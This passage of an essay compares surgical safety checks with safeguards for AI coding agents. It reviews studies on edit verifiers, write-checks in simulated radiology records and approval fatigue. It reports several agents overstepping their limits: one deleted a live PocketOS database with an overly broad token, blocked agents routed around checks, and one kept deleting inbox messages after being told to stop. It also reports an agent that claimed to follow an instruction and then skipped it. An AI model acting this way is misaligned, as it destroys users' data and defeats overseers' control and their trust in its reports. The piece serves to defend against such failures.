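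The second kind was edits to program files. Before applying 640 edits, Althoubi slightly altered the files, as another programmer might after an agent has read a file but before it makes its edit. The results depended heavily on how each edit identified its place in the file.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the old code, which must match exactly | 17.6% | 0% |
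| Quotes the old code, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotes the old code, accepting a close match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Gives line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Using line numbers to identify which lines to edit fails for the same reason as counting vertebrae in a patient who has an extra one. A new line near the top of the file shifts every number below it, so the edit overwrites the wrong lines. Naming the function to replace was also risky, because some files contained two functions with the same name. In 12.7% of those edits, the edit changed the wrong function, even when nobody had altered the file.

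Close matching completed 98% of single edits to altered files, but its silent failures rose to 39% on edits that changed two places at once. Althoubi also built a more cautious tool that refuses an edit if the quoted passage is very short or resembles more than one place. It had one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but completed only 51% of the single edits to altered files.

These effects are large, but almost all the errors were artificial. Althoubi tested only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, and all of them were valid, so the study does not show how many of an agent's real mistakes the verifier would catch.

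The verifier also lacks a record of what the user asked for, which would be the equivalent of the consent form that a surgical team compares with the operation during a time-out. Althoubi knew the target, having written it, but the verifier is never given it. The verifier can check whether an action is possible and unambiguous, but not whether anyone wants it. A verifier of this kind would have let the PocketOS command through, because the command was well formed and the volume existed.

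### Checking what an agent writes

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested checks that do cover content. They created 48 fictional cases in a simulated radiology records system and had six AI agents write documents such as a summary of who knew about a finding. For 43 of the cases, they made a second version with a plausible but misleading statement in an outside document. Each agent worked through all 91 versions three times, each time with different checks before its writes, for 1,638 runs in total.

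The lightest set-up checked only basics, such as whether the agent had permission to write. The next added 11 fixed rules, such as that any source the agent cites must exist and be current. The third also had a second language model compare each write with the documents available to the agent. An error was serious if it could immediately affect a patient's care, such as recording the wrong side.

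| Checks before each write | Runs with a serious error | Change, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% | |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | −2.8 (−6.1 to 0.5) |
| Permissions, rules and language-model checker | 13.2% | −6.2 (−9.5 to −3.0) |

Together, the rules and the checker prevented about a third of the serious errors. The rules alone may have had no effect, since the interval for their effect includes zero. The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. Error rates under basic permissions ranged from 7.3% to 27.1%, depending on the agent.

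In one case, a letter from another hospital contradicted the department's own report about which of a patient's lungs had collapsed, an error similar to the one in the mistaken clinic letter. Even with every check in place, 17.4% of runs across all the misleading versions ended in a serious error. The agents had usually read the misleading document, and 58% of their false written statements cited it as the source. Trusting the wrong evidence was therefore a bigger problem than overlooking evidence.

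About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. In the collapsed-lung case, the checks blocked one agent's correct summary four times. The agent then asked for clarification and made no serious error, but it never saved the summary. Overall, unnecessary blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, because an agent could revise its entry and try again.

Eminovic and colleagues also replaced the checker with a larger, more capable model for two of the agents. Errors did not fall, though the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The team suggests flagging any statement that conflicts with another source and having a person confirm it before the agent closes the task. This would work well in the collapsed-lung case, because the correct side was already in the department's report.

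### Agents that promise a check and skip it

The nurses in Copenhagen ticked many time-out items that nobody had said aloud. What an AI agent reports can likewise differ from what it does. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, told six models to read 50 files one at a time but gave them a tool that could process the files in a batch. Under the default wording, the models complied in none of 60 sessions. In each of its ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction and then used the batch shortcut.

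Compliance varied with the task and the wording of the instructions. Across 2,031 sessions in 13 experiments, the models nearly always recorded a reason for each decision when told to (97%), but rarely masked personal details before analysing a file (4%). An explicit ban on batch reading raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance to 100% but left GPT-4o's at zero. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from zero to 74.7%. This is good evidence for removing a shortcut instead of forbidding it.

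Nine people then judged the sessions from the models' written answers alone. Their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the model had followed the instruction. A program that checked the tool-use logs was right at least 95% of the time.

The models in this study are well out of date, so zero is not a fair estimate for current agents. Shin also goes too far in arguing that no reader could reliably detect the gap from text. The proof shows only that a reader cannot extract information the text does not contain, and the text may contain some. Language models that judged the same answers were right 40% to 53% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. The practical advice is still sound. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent carried out a check should read the log rather than the agent's summary.

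### Do users read what they approve?

Many agents ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file, which makes the user the last check, much like the team at a time-out. The weakness is "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

Nobody seems to have measured directly how often users approve a prompt without reading it, but several studies have measured closely related behavior. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't show how often users skip the reading, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too.

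Anthropic's experiment is more informative. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

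Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers had less reason to care because they were not working on their own projects. The true detection rate could be a good deal higher among people guarding their own company's data. Still, surgical teams in Mainz let 46% of planted errors pass while treating real children.

In a simulation for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. Twelve of them approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, though nobody had requested it. Some may have read the prompt and thought the deletion helpful, so these approvals don't necessarily show inattention.

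Thirty-five of Yan's other participants first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They did worse, blocking only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the assistant's requests.

Professional developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who did not (43%). The difference remained after adjustment for how much people used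 agents, which suggests that it did not arise only because heavy users hear about more problems. Knowing about the risk does not seem to be enough to make developers review actions closely.

Part of the problem is that approval prompts often don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A command to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine whatever the script does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial tools show only the raw command on a single line. Such a prompt would have shown Crane a string of letters and digits and given little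 reason to refuse.

### Six surgical features and one database

Six features of the surgical checks might help an agent's user. The table applies each to the PocketOS deletion and shows whether anyone has tested something similar with agents.

| Surgical feature | Equivalent for the deletion | Evidence for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Name the exact target | Show the volume's name, environment and contents | Argued only |
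| Mark the target itself | Put a label on the volume that Railway's system must read | Tested for code edits, argued for databases |
| Check just before the irreversible step | Hold every deletion until a check passes | Tested with simulated records and planted commands |
| Use a source independent of the agent | Consult Railway's records and the user's request | Partly tested |
| Check again when the actor changes | Require new permission when an agent uses a person's token | Argued only |
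| Give someone authority to stop | Make a refusal that the agent cannot get round | Partly tested |

The deletion command named an exact target, but in a form that only a computer could recognise. A surgical team would have the same difficulty if the consent form gave Pardoe's knee as a ten-digit code. A prompt saying "Delete the live PocketOS bookings database" would have given a person a reasonable chance of noticing the mistake. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend that prompts also make clear whether an action is reversible.

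Crane wants the user to type the volume's name, or approve by text message or email, so that the agent cannot confirm the action itself. Asking the user to type the name is like asking Pardoe "Which knee?" instead of "Left knee, correct?", since the user has to produce the answer. Such requests should probably be rare, because a user who typed 50 names a day would soon start copying them from the prompt.

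A mark is harder to misread than a name because it is on the target. Quoting the old code in an edit works similarly, and Althoubi's results show how much safer this is than giving a line number. A database volume could carry a label that the hosting company's software reads before deleting anything.

Software could also avoid a weakness of skin marks: a missing one is easy to overlook. Railway's system could refuse to delete any volume not labelled "disposable", which would protect a production volume that nobody had labelled. The person who set up the test copy would have to apply the label, and the agent would have to be unable to add or change labels. Otherwise the agent could label the wrong volume and then delete it, repeating its own mistake just as a skin mark copied from a mistaken theatre list repeats the list's error.

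A late check works only if it covers every route to the action, whoever performs it. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours, during which the customer could undo them. But the agent used an older route, meant for automated programs, that deleted the volume immediately. Surgery had the same gap when nerve blocks were given before the time-out.

Checking a source independent of the agent would have been especially useful to PocketOS. A second model that read only the agent's explanation might have accepted that the volume belonged to the test environment. Railway's records could have shown that the live service was using the volume, and the user's request would have shown that nobody wanted a deletion.

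Anthropic's automated check uses both kinds of evidence. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it inspects the current state of the project's files. It also compares actions with what the user asked for. In one case inside the company, a user wanted read-only access to billing records, and the check blocked the agent's attempt to use a role with full administrative control. This is a single example chosen by the company, but a similar comparison could have stopped the PocketOS deletion.

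The Universal Protocol requires another time-out when a different person performs a patient's next procedure. At PocketOS, a person created the token for one purpose and an agent used it for another, and nothing prompted a new check. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The same risk arises when one agent hands a task to another, or when a user clicks "always allow" and the rule still applies a month later. After a handoff, the second agent should go back to the user's original request, because the first agent's summary may contain a mistake. This seems sensible, but no study appears to have measured whether it reduces errors.

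Stopping an agent should be easier than stopping a surgeon, because software can block an action automatically, while a person may need courage to speak up. But a blocked agent may look for another way to reach the same result. At PocketOS, the agent worked around the credential mismatch. In the radiology study, 24% of the runs in which the checks had correctly blocked something still ended in a serious error. Sometimes the agent deleted the blocked sentence and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

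Anthropic's system returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If Crane could have ruled out deletion as a fix for the login problem, the agent would have had no reason to try another volume. Simply telling an agent to stop is a much weaker check. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from a real inbox, despite an instruction to confirm first, and continued after the researcher told it to stop.

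### Where the comparison runs out

A surgeon may perform a few operations a day, but an agent can take thousands of actions. If an agent took 2,000 actions a day and each needed a one-minute time-out, the time-outs would take more than 33 hours. An automatic check is fast enough, but with a 7% false alarm rate, the rate of Althoubi's command verifier, it would raise about 140 false alarms a day. A person who had to review all of them would be in the same situation as Anthropic's testers when they approved nearly everything.

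False alarms are much less of a problem if they go back to the agent, which can revise the action and try again without getting tired or annoyed. A person could then review only the few actions that are both important and hard to reverse. This fits Anthropic's advice that users should still review high-stakes changes to live systems. A developer who sees two such requests a day may read them far more carefully than the testers read their fiftieth prompt, though nobody has shown this.

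Somebody still has to decide which actions belong in that small group. Yan built a language-model tool that sorted software functions by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation of a "never" rule, the tool let through 14% of the functions that the rule should have blocked. Many of the test cases were deliberately difficult, but a missed deletion is the kind of error that matters for these checks.

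Unlike surgeons, agents rarely have anything as specific as a consent form. A developer may write "fix the login problem" and leave the agent to choose the steps. That request does not authorise deleting a database, but it does not clearly rule it out either. In Wu's survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

A written plan could serve as the consent form. The agent would list the steps and the systems it expected to change, the user would approve the list, and software would block anything outside it. A plan for the PocketOS task might have said "correct the credential in the test environment". The software would then have blocked any deletion, whichever volume it affected. Users seem to look at plans more closely than at single commands, since Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Plans also give people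 more to disagree with, so the gap may partly reflect differences of taste. And if the user approved a plan that named the wrong database, the check would confirm the mistake, as a surgical check does when the consent form names the wrong knee.

A second model may also repeat the first one's error, in which case it adds much less protection than an independent check would. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to miss many of the same errors. A different model may help, but two different models can still be misled by the same letter.

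Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of whether a person and a model miss dangerous commands independently. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the check caught (15%). The commands the check missed were therefore also harder for people to spot, or at least no easier. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

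### Rehearsal, undo and enforced permissions

Unlike a surgeon, an AI agent can often test a change on a copy first, or list the change's effects before making it. Railway already lets users collect changes and review them before any take effect. A preview of the PocketOS deletion could have shown that the live database would be deleted. Railway's system would have had to produce that preview, because the agent would only have described what it expected to happen.

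Being able to undo an action is even more valuable. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including deletions of backups and those made through the older route. If this had been in place in April, Crane could have reversed the deletion within minutes of noticing it. The rental firms might have lost service briefly rather than losing a weekend of bookings. A delay helps less with silent failures, because the 48 hours can pass before anyone notices the problem. Delaying deletions also can't reverse a payment or recall a confidential file that the agent has published.

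Enforced permissions would have prevented the deletion, because a token that worked only in the test environment could not have affected the live database, whatever the agent guessed. This is a forcing function, like withholding the scalpel blade, but it doesn't rely on a nurse to enforce it. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited in this way. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but accepts that the website didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the token had far broader permissions than managing web addresses required.

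Limiting what an agent can access also reduces the number of permission prompts. Anthropic found that running its coding agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage, cut these prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. But a sandbox must be set up correctly, and an agent that has to change a live system cannot stay inside one. For PocketOS, it would have been sensible to restrict the token first, then delay deletions, and ask a person only about a deletion that still had to reach the live database.
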